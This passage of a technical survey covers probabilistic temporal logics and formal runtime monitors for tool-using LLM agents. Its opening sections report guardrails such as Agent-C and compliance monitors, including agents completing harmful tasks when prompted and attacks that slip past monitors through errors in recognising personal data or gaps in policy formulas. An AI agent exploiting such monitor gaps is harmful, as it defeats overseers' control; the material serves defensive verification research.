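When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If Z3 does not confirm this, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Because the logic is undecidable, Z3 may time out. Agent-C then rejects the call too, which may block a harmless action but does not let a forbidden one through. Agent-C gives a weaker guarantee for rules about the future. For example, an agent may open a file that it must close later, because closing it is still possible. If the agent then stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only record that the session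 ended in error.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents. The table gives results for the shop tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec uses hand-written rules, and DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge.

| Guardrail | Followed policy | Followed policy and completed the task | Completed a harmful task when prompted to |
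|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |

The last column covers 17 tasks run three times each, so 2.0% is one of the 51 runs. Agent-C's 100% follows from its design and applies to the rules as written. One company policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the published formula only checks that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not that the customer owns such a card.

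The second column of results is more informative, because a guardrail that blocks everything would score zero there. Agents with Agent-C completed the most shop tasks, presumably because the model had to look for a permitted action after each rejection. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better, with 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, completed 29.4% of the harmful shop tasks without a guardrail and none with Agent-C. Across the ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B took 44% longer with Agent-C than without a guardrail.

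Several systems use related languages. *AgentLTL* (2026) states temporal rules directly over the names and argument types of an agent's tools, and uses them to score how well the agent followed a procedure. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses policies in Datalog, a rule language for databases. Datalog is decidable, so the monitor always returns a verdict.

None of these systems uses probabilities in its rules or needs a probabilistic model of the agent, and each verdict concerns one run. PCTL monitors such as ProbGuard instead use a probabilistic model and a fixed set of labels.

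A precise rule is of little use if the trace does not record the events it refers to. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies five general rules to recorded agent runs. One of them requires an earlier approval for every destructive action. The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can also set time limits such as "within the last 24 hours". They flagged 71.8% of 483 attack sequences from the STAC collection. In the AgentDojo collection, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

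The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so "approved earlier" was always false and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a keyword search would have given the same results. In banking tasks, where legitimate users also transfer money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The logic worked correctly, since two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC sequences.

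Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, instead record the necessary events themselves. Their monitor enforces parts of the European Union's data protection law. One rule is that after a person s has asked for erasure, the agent must never disclose s again:

∀s G(Erasure(s) → G ¬Mentions(s))

Another constraint requires consent before the agent uses personal data for marketing. Only the application's opt-in mechanism can create a consent event, so a user cannot create one by writing "I already consented yesterday".

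The monitor still needs a program that recognises personal data in free text. When Kahani and colleagues gave this program a 10% error rate for each category of data, at most 12% of attacks succeeded and the false-alarm rate was at most 16%. With perfect recognition, no attack succeeded. The successful attacks therefore succeeded because of errors in turning text into predicates. A formula in which every predicate is either true or false cannot account for such errors.

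## Conditions on whole runs: PCTL*, fixed points and conditional probability

PCTL assigns probabilities to runs, but allows only one temporal operator inside each P operator. This excludes many requirements that impose two conditions on the same run. For example, a delivery car should, with probability at least r, reach its goal and stay in its lane throughout:

P≥r(F goal ∧ G inLane)

"Throughout" includes the drive after the car reaches the goal. If the car only had to stay in its lane until it arrived, the PCTL formula P≥r(inLane U (goal ∧ inLane)) would be enough.

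### PCTL*

The logic PCTL* removes the restriction. Its state formulas have the same grammar as those of PCTL, but its path formulas combine freely:

φ ::= Φ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | X φ | φ₁ U φ₂

A state formula Φ is true of a run if it holds in the run's first state. Path formulas with no P operators are exactly the formulas of LTL, so PCTL* can put a probability bound on any LTL formula.

Separate bounds on the two conditions cannot replace a bound on their conjunction. For example, two chains might both start in a state labelled inLane and then move to one of two final states, each with probability 0.5.

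| Chain | Labels of the two final states | P(F goal) | P(G inLane) | P(F goal ∧ G inLane) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | goal and inLane; no labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | goal only; inLane only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This does not yet prove that PCTL is too weak, because the nested PCTL formula P≥0.5(F(goal ∧ P≥1(G inLane))) is true in chain A and false in chain B. A proof has to show that every PCTL formula, however nested, has the wrong truth value on some chain.

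### Why no PCTL formula is equivalent

If r is 1, PCTL can state the requirement as P≥1(F goal) ∧ P≥1(G inLane). For r strictly between 0 and 1, Lin and Lin (2022), in *On Probabilistic ω-Pushdown Systems, and ω-Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, call it well known that no PCTL formula is equivalent to the requirement, but they do not prove it. A proof can adapt an idea that Liu, Song and colleagues (2015) use for a different formula in *A Simple Probabilistic Extension of Modal Mu-calculus*. They treat the transition probabilities of a small chain as variables and ask which conditions on them a formula can impose.

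| State | Labels | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| D, driving | inLane | C with probability x, H with y, O with z |
| C, at the customer | goal, inLane | D |
| H, parked at home | inLane | stays in H |
| O, off the lane | none | stays in O |

Let t = y/(y + z), the probability that the car ends up in H rather than O once it is in C. To meet the requirement, the car must go to C on its first move, because its only other moves are final, and must later end up in H. The probability of this is x · t. If x = 0.5, y = 0.3 and z = 0.2, then t = 0.6 and the car meets the requirement with probability 0.3.

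The same number is P(G inLane) − P(G(inLane ∧ ¬goal)), here 0.6 − 0.3. PCTL can compare each probability with a fixed bound, but it cannot subtract one from the other.

Turning this into a proof requires listing every probability that a P operator could test in this chain. Without step limits, the probabilities are 0, 1, x, y, z, x + y, x + z, y + z, t and 1 − t. Step limits add 1 − xᵏ, t(1 − xᵏ) and (1 − t)(1 − xᵏ) for whole numbers k.

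Suppose some PCTL formula were equivalent to the requirement with r = 0.3. We can vary x and t together so that x · t stays at 0.3, for instance from x = 0.5 and t = 0.6 to x = 0.6 and t = 0.5. Every probability in the list except 0 and 1 then changes, and each takes any given value at only finitely many points. The formula contains only finitely many bounds, so at some point none of these changing probabilities equals a bound. Reducing t slightly at that point changes none of the comparisons, so the formula's truth value stays the same. But x · t drops below 0.3, so the requirement goes from true to false, which contradicts the assumed equivalence. The same argument works for every r strictly between 0 and 1.

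### Checking an LTL formula with an automaton

A PCTL* checker still works from the inside out, but it translates each path formula into an automaton and applies the product construction from the lane-change example. For the delivery car, three automaton states are enough: "no goal yet", "goal reached" and "has left the lane".

In the example, the car moves from (D, no goal yet) to (C, goal reached) with probability 0.5 and from there to (D, goal reached). Let p be the probability of parking from this last pair. The car can park either at once or after visiting the customer again, so p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. The result is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before.

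With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a bottom component, a set of states that it can never leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. For a formula about infinitely many steps, whether the automaton accepts the run therefore depends only on which bottom component of the product it enters. As Katoen puts it, the probability of the formula is the probability of reaching an accepting component. The checker finds this probability by solving linear equations, as it does for "eventually".

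The automaton is usually deterministic, meaning that it has exactly one next state for each combination of labels, so that the checker doesn't count a run twice. It is enough, though, for the automaton to be unambiguous, meaning that it has at most one accepting run on each input. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) uses a result by Baier and colleagues that handles unambiguous automata in time polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the automaton.

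The automaton can be large. A deterministic automaton for F goal₁ ∧ … ∧ F goalₙ needs a state for each set of goals the car may have visited, which makes 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten goals and over a million for twenty. According to Katoen, PCTL checking takes time linear in the length of the formula, whereas Liu and colleagues report that only exponential algorithms are known for LTL.

This growth depends on the formula, not the model, and most safety constraints are short. The product also needs no extra data, because the checker builds it from the fitted chain. For a constraint like the delivery car's, PCTL* is therefore better than adding memory to the chain by hand and learning it again.

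### "Infinitely often" does not need PCTL*

It is easy to overstate what PCTL lacks. A system that runs indefinitely might have to repeat a self-check forever, which LTL writes as G F check, "infinitely often check". Lin and Lin write that PCTL cannot express the infinitely repeated occurrence of an event. On finite chains it can. Katoen gives the nested formula

P≥p(F P≥1(G P≥1(F check)))

and states that it holds exactly when "infinitely often check" has probability at least p. The reason is again that almost every run ends in a bottom component. If the component contains a check state, the run visits it infinitely often, and if not, the checks stop. The inner part of the formula identifies the states from which checks are certain to recur, and the outer part bounds the probability of reaching one. No information is lost at the inner P operators because the only probabilities that matter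 there are 1 and less than 1.

If the system has a 0.7 probability of entering a loop with regular checks and a 0.3 probability of entering a loop without checks, the inner part, P≥1(G P≥1(F check)), is true throughout the first loop and false elsewhere. The probability of reaching a state where it is true is therefore 0.7, which is also the probability that checks recur forever. "Eventually always a", written F G a, has a similar translation, P≥p(F P≥1(G a)).

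The translation can fail on infinite chains. Suppose a system that is still running breaks down permanently with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and performs a check in every round it survives. The probability that it survives forever, and so checks infinitely often, is about 0.29. But at the start of each round there is some chance that no further check will happen, so the inner part of the formula is never true and the outer probability is 0.

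The logic ω-PCTL adds "infinitely often" and "eventually always" to PCTL as operators that can be combined with "and" and "or". On finite Markov chains this is only a convenience, because the argument about bottom components also covers these combinations. Lin and Lin study ω-PCTL on probabilistic pushdown systems, which can have infinitely many configurations because they have an unlimited stack, like that of a program with recursive calls. They prove that model checking is undecidable even for systems with a stack and no other state. It becomes decidable if every "until" has a step limit.

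### Fixed points and risk per step

Some systems will fail eventually, however well built they are, because a small risk recurs forever. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hacker who guesses a password at random. The server blocks the hacker for a while after three wrong guesses, and then the hacker starts guessing again. The PCTL formula P≥1(F attacked) is true whether the password has two characters or twenty, so the probability of ever breaking in doesn't measure how secure the password is. A limit on the risk at each step would be more useful.

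Their logic PμTL can state such a limit. It attaches probabilities only to "next", and obtains statements about longer runs from fixed points:

f ::= true | false | a | ¬a | Z | X≥p f | X>p f | f ∧ f | f ∨ f | μZ.f | νZ.f

The formula νZ.f defines the largest set of states Z that satisfies Z = f, and μZ.f defines the smallest. So νZ.(a ∧ X≥0.5 Z) is true in a state if that state belongs to a region where every state has label a and the next step stays in the region with probability at least 0.5. To find the largest such region, a program starts with all states and repeatedly removes those that break the condition until none do, which takes at most one round per state.

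For the password example, the formula is νZ.(¬attacked ∧ X≥p Z) with p = (n − 3)/(n − 2), where n is the number of possible passwords. The hacker's best chance is the third guess, which succeeds with probability 1/(n − 2) because two candidates have already been ruled out. For passwords of eight letters and digits, n is about 2.2 × 10¹⁴. PCTL could separate short passwords from long ones with a step limit on F attacked, but someone would have to choose the limit.

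Total risk can grow with the number of steps even when the risk at each step is limited. A car that stays in its lane with probability 0.99 at each step satisfies νZ.(inLane ∧ X≥0.99 Z), but the probability that it stays there for 100 steps is about 0.37.

Liu and colleagues prove that PCTL has no equivalent of νZ.(a ∧ X≥0.5 Z) by comparing two chains. The straight chain passes through n states labelled a and ends in a state without a. The other chain is the same except that its first state loops back to itself with probability 0.5. That state alone forms a region of the required kind, so the formula is true there. The formula is false in the straight chain because every state moves towards the end with probability 1, so no such region exists. But a PCTL formula with at most n nested temporal operators has the same truth value in both chains, because both reach the end with probability 1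 and each nested "next" operator reaches only one step further. (If the formula also has step limits, n must exceed those too.) Since n can be arbitrarily large, no PCTL formula distinguishes the two chains for every n.

Conversely, PμTL has no equivalent of the simple PCTL formula P≥0.5(F a). Take a state that loops back to itself with probability x, moves to a final state without a with probability y, and moves to a final state with a with probability z. The probability of F a is z/(y + z), so the PCTL formula is true exactly if z is at least y. PμTL can only compare one-step probabilities with fixed thresholds. For any given PμTL formula, if x is close enough to 1, y and z are both below every positive threshold in the formula, so its truth value does not depend on which of them is larger.

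So neither logic contains the other. But if formulas may use only the bounds "probability 1" and "probability above 0", PμTL can express everything PCTL can on finite chains, and more. For example, PCTL cannot express νZ.(a ∧ X>0 X>0 Z), which is true if the run can continue forever with a holding at every second step.

Checking PμTL is in the complexity class UP ∩ co-UP. Roughly, this means that no polynomial algorithm is known for all formulas, but the problem is probably not among the truly hard ones. The difficulty comes from formulas that alternate μ and ν, which none of the examples above do. Engineers may also want to know whether any chain could satisfy a set of constraints. This is decidable for PμTL, though it can take doubly exponential time, whereas *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) shows that it is undecidable for PCTL. Liu and colleagues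 also point to a richer logic by Castro, Kilmurray and Piterman, which adds fixed points to the whole of PCTL and is more expressive than even PCTL*.

### Conditional probability

Many safety requirements concern rare circumstances. Suppose a car's main sensor fails in one run out of a thousand and the car always crashes when it does. If it never crashes otherwise, the car satisfies P≤0.01(F crash), although it has no way of coping with the failure. A conditional bound reveals the problem:

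P≤0.01(F crash | F sensorFailure)

Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, adds such formulas to PCTL and calls the result cpCTL. His own application is anonymity, where the question is how probable it is that a certain person sent a message, given what an observer has seen. On a Markov chain, the conditional probability has its usual definition:

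P(φ | ψ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) / P(ψ)

In the lane-change chain, the car begins a lane change with probability 0.98, and the probability that it begins one and later slows down is 0.1617. Given a lane change, it therefore slows down with probability 0.1617 / 0.98 = 0.165. The condition can also be the later event, which is useful for diagnosis. The car slows down with total probability 0.1817, so given that it slows down, it had begun a lane change with probability 0.1617 / 0.1817 = 0.89.

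If ψ has probability 0, the quotient is undefined, and P≤0.01(φ | ψ) counts as true under Andrés's definition. This is dangerous for learned models because if no sensor failure occurs in the training data, plain counting gives it probability 0, and the constraint holds automatically. An engineer should therefore also check that ψ has positive probability.

Andrés proves that cpCTL is more expressive than PCTL, but writes out the proof only for PCTL formulas that are a single upper bound on a probability. The argument used for the delivery car covers all PCTL formulas. Take a chain that moves from its start to one of three final states: one labelled A and B with probability p, one labelled only B with probability q, and one without labels. Then P≤0.5(F A | F B) is true exactly if p ≤ q. A PCTL formula can compare p, q and p + q with fixed numbers, but not p with q. So for any PCTL formula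 there is again a point with p = q where a tiny change in the probabilities changes whether the constraint is true but not whether the formula is.

PCTL* cannot express the conditional bound either, for the same reason. The chain has only three runs, and any path formula is true or false of each, so its probability is a sum of some of the numbers p, q and 1 − p − q. A program can still check a conditional bound on a Markov chain by computing two PCTL* probabilities and dividing them, but PCTL* itself cannot express the division.

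### Conditional bounds when a policy chooses

In an MDP, an upper bound must hold for every policy, so the checker needs the highest conditional probability that any policy can produce. It cannot find this by maximising the numerator and denominator separately.

| Route | P(skid) | P(skid and crash) | P(crash given skid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain road | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| motorway | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

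The highest conditional probability of a crash given a skid is 0.50, but dividing the highest P(skid and crash) by the highest P(skid) gives 0.010 / 0.10 = 0.10.

The table also shows a weakness of conditional constraints. A policy that takes the motorway violates P≤0.2(F crash | F skid) and one that takes the mountain road satisfies it, even though the motorway has half as many crashes. A learning agent could also satisfy the constraint by causing harmless skids. If the car on the motorway skidded harmlessly in another 2% of runs, the conditional probability would fall to 0.005 / 0.03 ≈ 0.17 without preventing any crashes. A conditional bound should therefore be used together with an ordinary bound on crashes.

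Finding the worst policy is also harder than in PCTL, where a policy that depends only on the current state is enough. With conditional probabilities, the best choice in one branch can depend on another branch that the same run never visits. Suppose that half of all runs take a branch in which the car always skids and then crashes with probability 0.1. In the other half, the policy can either avoid a skid or cause one, after which the car crashes with probability 0.3. Causing the skid raises the overall probability of a crash given a skid from 0.1 to 0.2, so the worst policy does so. If the crash probability in the first branch were 0.5, causing the skid would lower the overall probability from 0.5 to 0.4, so the worst policy would avoid it.

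Andrés shows that the policy needs a little memory. It can follow one fixed rule until the run has determined whether φ or ψ holds, and then switch to another. In one of his examples, the best policy takes a different action when it returns to its starting state, while policies that always take the same action there achieve a conditional probability of 0 at best. Choosing actions at random brings no advantage. His algorithm for MDPs takes exponential time, so a conditional constraint is much faster to check once the learned policy is fixed, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

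### Grading violations with robust PCTL

Many constraints have the form "if the environment behaves, the system is safe". In PCTL one might write

P≥0.9(G sensorsOk) → P≥0.95(G inLane)

If the sensors fail briefly in 20% of runs, the part before the arrow is false. The whole formula is then true even if the car never drives in its lane.

Zimmermann addresses this with robust PCTL, which has the same syntax but five truth values. For "always a", they correspond to five grades, from best to worst:

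- a holds at every step.
- a holds at all but finitely many steps.
- a holds at infinitely many steps.
- a holds at one step or more.
- a never holds.

The value of P≥0.9(G a) is the highest grade that runs reach or exceed with probability at least 0.9. An implication is fully true only if its conclusion has at least as high a grade as its premise. Suppose the sensors sometimes fail but, with probability at least 0.9, eventually work for good. The car may then leave its lane for a time, but with probability at least 0.95 it must eventually return and stay there.

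The grades are coarse, so a car that spends a million steps outside its lane and then returns for good gets the same grade as one that leaves it for a single step. Ordinary PCTL with a step limit is more useful for a car, because one step outside the lane can be fatal. Robust PCTL suits systems that can recover from faults, such as a server.

The extra values do not make checking much harder. Zimmermann's algorithm uses automata with at most three states for the grades of "always" and runs in polynomial time, as PCTL model checking does.

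Robust PCTL can express everything that PCTL can, but Zimmermann leaves open whether it can express more on finite chains. The answer seems to be no for formulas that use only lower bounds on probabilities. PCTL does not directly express the two middle grades, "all but finitely many steps" and "infinitely many steps", but Katoen gives nested PCTL formulas for them. Translating a robust formula this way, one grade at a time, yields several ordinary PCTL formulas, which are longer and much harder to read.

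## Constraints on many executions at once

Suppose a bank models how it handles loan applications as a Markov chain, with probabilities learned from past cases and one start state for each type of applicant. A fairness constraint might require two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, to have the same probability of approval.

PCTL can require a probability of exactly 0.44 in both start states, but the bank may approve 44% or 60% as long as the two numbers agree. Such a requirement on a set of runs taken together is a hyperproperty. (Monotonicity of a neural network is a hyperproperty without probabilities, since it compares two inputs.)

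PCTL cannot state the constraint that two start states have equal approval probabilities. Suppose both start states satisfied some PCTL formula Φ exactly when these probabilities are equal. Take a chain that approves or rejects each applicant in one step. Both start states satisfy Φ if both probabilities are 0.3 or both are 0.4. Now let the first be 0.3 and the second 0.4. Whether a state satisfies Φ depends only on what can happen from that state onwards, so both start states still satisfy Φ even though the probabilities differ, which contradicts the assumption. The same proof works for PCTL*. Adding a common initial state that picks an applicant at random does not help, because a formula there can compare the two probabilities and their average only with fixed numbers.

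### HyperPCTL

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, add variables for states and arithmetic on probabilities:

ψ ::= ∀σ ψ | ∃σ ψ | true | a_σ | ψ ∧ ψ | ¬ψ | p ⋈ p

p ::= P(φ) | c | p + p | p − p | p · p

φ ::= X ψ | ψ U ψ | ψ U[k₁,k₂] ψ

The variable σ stands for a state in which a run starts, and a_σ means that label a holds at the current point of that run. P(φ) is now a number, c is a rational constant, and ⋈ may also be "=". The fairness constraint becomes

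∀σ ∀σ′ (start_σ ∧ start_σ′ ∧ same(σ, σ′) → P(F approved_σ) = P(F approved_σ′))

where same(σ, σ′) abbreviates a_σ ↔ a_σ′ for every label a except the protected attribute.

To evaluate a formula with n variables, the checker runs n copies of the chain side by side. A state of the combined chain is a list of n states, and the probability of a joint move is the product of the individual probabilities. Two copies of the seven-state lane-change chain have 49 combined states. If both start in S0, the probability that both cars eventually slow down is 0.1817² ≈ 0.033.

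The product assumes that the copies are independent, so 0.033 would be wrong for two cars that react to each other on the same road. One chain must describe those cars jointly, and PCTL can then express the constraint directly.

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate the semantics with a chain that has two initial states. Read as a loan process, it approves the first applicant at once with probability 0.4 and sends the application to a review with probability 0.2. For the second applicant these numbers are 0.3 and 0.7. The review approves 20% of the applications it receives. The approval probabilities are therefore

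0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

and the constraint holds. However, the second applicant has to go through the review in 70% of cases and the first in only 20%. A bank that considers this unfair must add P(F review_σ) = P(F review_σ′), which fails here.

Exact equality is too strict for probabilities learned by counting, since 44 approvals out of 100 in one group and 43 out of 100 in the other would violate it. The constraint P(F approved_σ) − P(F approved_σ′) ≤ 0.05 allows a small difference, and one inequality is enough because the quantifiers cover each pair in both orders. If the chain has labels for postcodes, same(σ, σ′) limits the comparison to applicants from the same postcode, so a bank could discriminate by postcode and still satisfy the formula.

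### Noninterference and differential privacy

Noninterference requires that a secret have no influence on what an outsider can observe. For instance, an agent with access to a confidential file should give the same public answers with the same probabilities whatever the file contains. With one start state for each possible content and two possible answers, the constraint is

∀σ ∀σ′ (start_σ ∧ start_σ′ → P(F yes_σ) = P(F yes_σ′) ∧ P(F no_σ) = P(F no_σ′))

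This formula ignores anything an outsider could learn before the answer, such as how long it took. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour therefore also give a version that compares the copies at every step, where l is an observable label:

∀σ ∀σ′ (l_σ ∧ l_σ′ → P(G(P(X l_σ) = P(X l_σ′))) = 1)

This version is too strict because it rules out some systems that have no secret to leak. For example, such a system might start in a state with label l and toss a coin, then show l forever after heads and never after tails. Two copies from the same start state can get different results, and from then on the probability of seeing l next is 1 for one copy and 0 for the other, so the formula is false.

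Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one entry in the dataset multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour use a survey about an embarrassing activity as an example. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

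Someone who did it says "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and someone who didn't says "yes" with probability 0.25. The survey therefore satisfies

∀σ ∀σ′ (did_σ ∧ didNot_σ′ → P(F yes_σ) ≤ 3 · P(F yes_σ′) ∧ P(F no_σ′) ≤ 3 · P(F no_σ))

Both inequalities hold with equality, so ε = ln 3 is the smallest value that works.

Using the same approach for the training of a learned model would require a start state for every possible dataset, and 100 yes-or-no entries already allow 2¹⁰⁰ datasets. HyperPCTL is therefore better suited to small protocols such as this survey.

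### The cost of more variables

The checker evaluates the innermost subformulas first, as in PCTL, but on the combined chain. For a comparison such as P(φ₁) = P(φ₂), it computes both probabilities before reducing the comparison to true or false, so neither has to be known in advance.

Checking a fixed formula takes time polynomial in the size of the chain, but the exponent grows with the number of variables. A chain with 1,000 states has a million combined states with two variables and a billion with three.

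Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that model checking HyperPCTL is PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers. Their proof uses a two-state chain in which each state loops back to itself and only one has the label x. Choosing a state for a quantified state variable σ then amounts to choosing "true" or "false" for a propositional variable, so HyperPCTL can encode any propositional formula with quantifiers over its variables. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

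Checking the fairness constraint takes much less computation than this suggests. Each of its P operators refers to only one copy, so a checker can compute P(F approved) once for every state of the original chain and compare the results, without building any pairs.

In an MDP, the probabilities also depend on the policy. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends HyperPCTL with quantifiers over policies. It shows that model checking is undecidable if policies may use memory and randomness, and decidable if a policy must always choose the same action in the same state. Even then, there can be many policies to consider. An MDP with 30 states and two actions in each has 2³⁰ such policies, or about a billion.

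The formula must also specify whether both applicants face the same policy. If each applicant can face a different policy, fairness under all policies fails whenever the policy has any real influence on approval, because one policy may be lenient and the other strict. Neither problem arises for a learned policy, because applying it to the MDP produces an ordinary Markov chain.

### Does HyperPCTL* exceed PCTL*?

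Like PCTL, HyperPCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P operator. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, remove this restriction. Their logic HyperPCTL* has variables for random runs instead of states. P[π₁,π₂](φ) is the probability that two independently drawn runs together satisfy φ, and φ can combine temporal operators freely. P operators can also refer to different runs when nested, as in

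P[π₁](P[π₂](a_π₁ U a_π₂) > 0.9) > 0.5

Here more than half of the runs π₁ must be such that a random π₂ satisfies the "until" formula with probability above 0.9.

Wang and colleagues claim that HyperPCTL* is strictly more expressive than PCTL*. Their proof uses a chain that moves from its start to one of three final states with probability 1/3 each. The formula states that a conditional probability equals 1/2:

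P(F(a₁ ∧ a₂)) / P(F a₂) = 1/2

(The original also has a condition on the initial state, which makes no difference here.) In this chain, the numerator is 1/3 and the denominator is 2/3. Wang and colleagues point out that every PCTL* path formula has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 there, and conclude that PCTL* cannot express the formula.

This argument excludes only translations that require a single PCTL* probability to equal 1/2. A PCTL* formula can also combine several bounds. For example, the conjunction of P=1/3(F(a₁ ∧ a₂)) and P=2/3(F a₂) is true in this chain. The formula "true" also holds in it, so no single chain can rule out every PCTL* translation.

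The theorem is nevertheless correct. If the chain reaches the state with both labels with probability p and the state with only a₂ with probability q, the quotient equals 1/2 if and only if p = q. The argument used earlier for conditional bounds shows that no PCTL* formula can test whether p = q for every p and q.

The claim that HyperPCTL* also contains HyperPCTL needs a similar qualification. HyperPCTL* has no quantifiers over states, so Wang and colleagues replace "there is a state" with a list of all the states in the given chain. This produces a different formula for each chain, but a claim about expressive power requires one formula that works for every chain. The translation also adds an initial state that leads to each of the |S| states with equal probability, and divides the bound by |S|. The divisor should be |S|², because two independent runs both move to a given state with probability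 1/|S|².

### Checking by sampling

Combined chains quickly become too large for exact methods, so most experiments estimate the probabilities from sampled runs. Wang and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test. To decide whether a probability exceeds 0.5, the test compares a hypothesis on each side, such as 0.49 and 0.51, and draws samples until one is sufficiently more likely than the other. The gap between them is the indifference region, and the test gives no guarantee if the true value lies inside it. For constraints on several probabilities, Wang and colleagues extend this region to several dimensions.

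Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use another method for the logic HyperPSTL, which describes real-valued signals in continuous time. They keep sampling until a confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the bound.

| System | Logic | Average number of samples | Longest average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat server, leak through response times | HyperPCTL* | 370–6,200 | 11 s |
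| program with 20 to 100 threads, noninterference | HyperPCTL* | 650–7,600 | 7 s |
| anonymous payment protocol, 100 or 1,000 people | HyperPCTL* | 280–1,100 | 3 s |
| cache with random replacement | HyperPCTL* | 110–11,000 | 29 s |
| thermostat | HyperPSTL | 28–610 | 730 s |
| Toyota engine controller | HyperPSTL | 59–460 | 180 s |
| networks of servers | HyperPSTL | 31–730 | 1,100 s |

The size of the system hardly affects the number of samples needed. The program with 100 threads has at least 100! states (about 10¹⁵⁸), but the test needed no more samples than with 20 threads. Precision matters much more, since making the indifference region ten times narrower typically required about ten times as many samples.

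Over 100 repetitions of each experiment, at least 98% of the verdicts were correct. The tests found real violations of noninterference in the threaded program and a leak in the chat server's response times.

A result of "no leak" would be less reliable for these two systems, because their formulas compare probabilities of the form P(secret₁ → output) instead of conditional probabilities. An implication is true whenever its premise is false, so every run with a different secret counts as a success. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output appears with probability 0.4 for one value and 0.5 for the other. The formula compares 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 with 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which reduces the difference from 0.1 to 0.05. With 1,000 equally likely secrets, the difference would be divided by 1,000, and almost any leak would pass the check.

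The engine experiment comes closest to a learned model, because the engine model contains a polynomial for the air flow whose five parameters come from measurements. The constraint concerns sensitivity to errors in such parameters. Two runs with different random parameters should take almost equally long to bring the ratio of air to fuel back to within 5% of its target. If Q means that the ratio is within this range, the formula is

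P[π₁,π₂]((¬Q_π₁ ∧ ¬Q_π₂) U ((Q_π₁ ∧ F≤δ Q_π₂) ∨ (Q_π₂ ∧ F≤δ Q_π₁))) ≥ b

For b = 0.99, it failed with δ = 0.15 seconds and held with δ = 0.20 seconds. The experiment varied only the engine speed, around a mean of 2,500 revolutions per minute, and kept the five fitted parameters fixed, so it does not show how much errors in learning those parameters would matter.

The sample counts also show that a short test can establish little. For b = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the checker stopped after 59 pairs of runs, the smallest possible number. If the true probability were 0.95, all 59 pairs would pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, and with fewer pairs this probability would exceed the 0.05 that 95% confidence allows.

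The proof of the confidence guarantee has a gap. It uses a formula that assumes a fixed number of samples, but the checker recalculates the interval after every batch and stops as soon as the result is clear enough. Checking repeatedly makes a wrong verdict more likely, especially when the true probability is close to the bound.

The experiment with servers uses nested P operators. The outer operator fixes a run for one server, and the inner ones give the probabilities that another server overloads much earlier or much later. The constraint required these two probabilities to differ by at most 0.1 in at least 90% of cases. It held when "much" meant five time units and failed when it meant 0.1 time units. A large time margin makes the constraint easy to satisfy because both probabilities approach 0.

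*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) replaces the ratio test with a Bayesian one. In its experiments, two robots move at random on a grid, and the probability that they collide within three or eight steps must stay below 0.5. The Bayesian test needed between 8 and about 8,800 samples. The ratio test often needed more, and in several cases it did not reach a verdict within 30 minutes. On a nested formula, which required a robot to reach its goal while avoiding collisions, the ratio test never finished, but the Bayesian test took at most 6.3 seconds.

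Das and Prabhakar attribute the failures on the simple formula to a collision probability of exactly 0, which they treat as a boundary of the permitted range from 0 to 0.5. But no probability can be below 0, so only the boundary at 0.5 matters. A one-sided ratio test between 0.49 and 0.51 with 1% error rates would decide after about 115 samples without a collision. The comparison therefore exaggerates the Bayesian method's advantage on simple formulas.

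The bound of 0.5 is also very lenient for collisions. Eight samples without a collision are strong evidence that the probability is below 0.5, but they would occur 66% of the time even if the robots collided in 5% of runs.

For fairness constraints, a finite sample also cannot confirm that two approval probabilities are exactly equal, because a tiny difference would produce almost the same data. It can confirm only that they differ by less than some tolerance.

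### Limits on a whole fleet at every step

Some constraints concern how many executions are in a certain state at the same time. Suppose a fleet of taxis operates in two zones, A and B. All taxis start in A, and each switches zones with probability 0.9 at every step. A constraint of this kind is that no more than 85% of the fleet should be in A at any time after the start.

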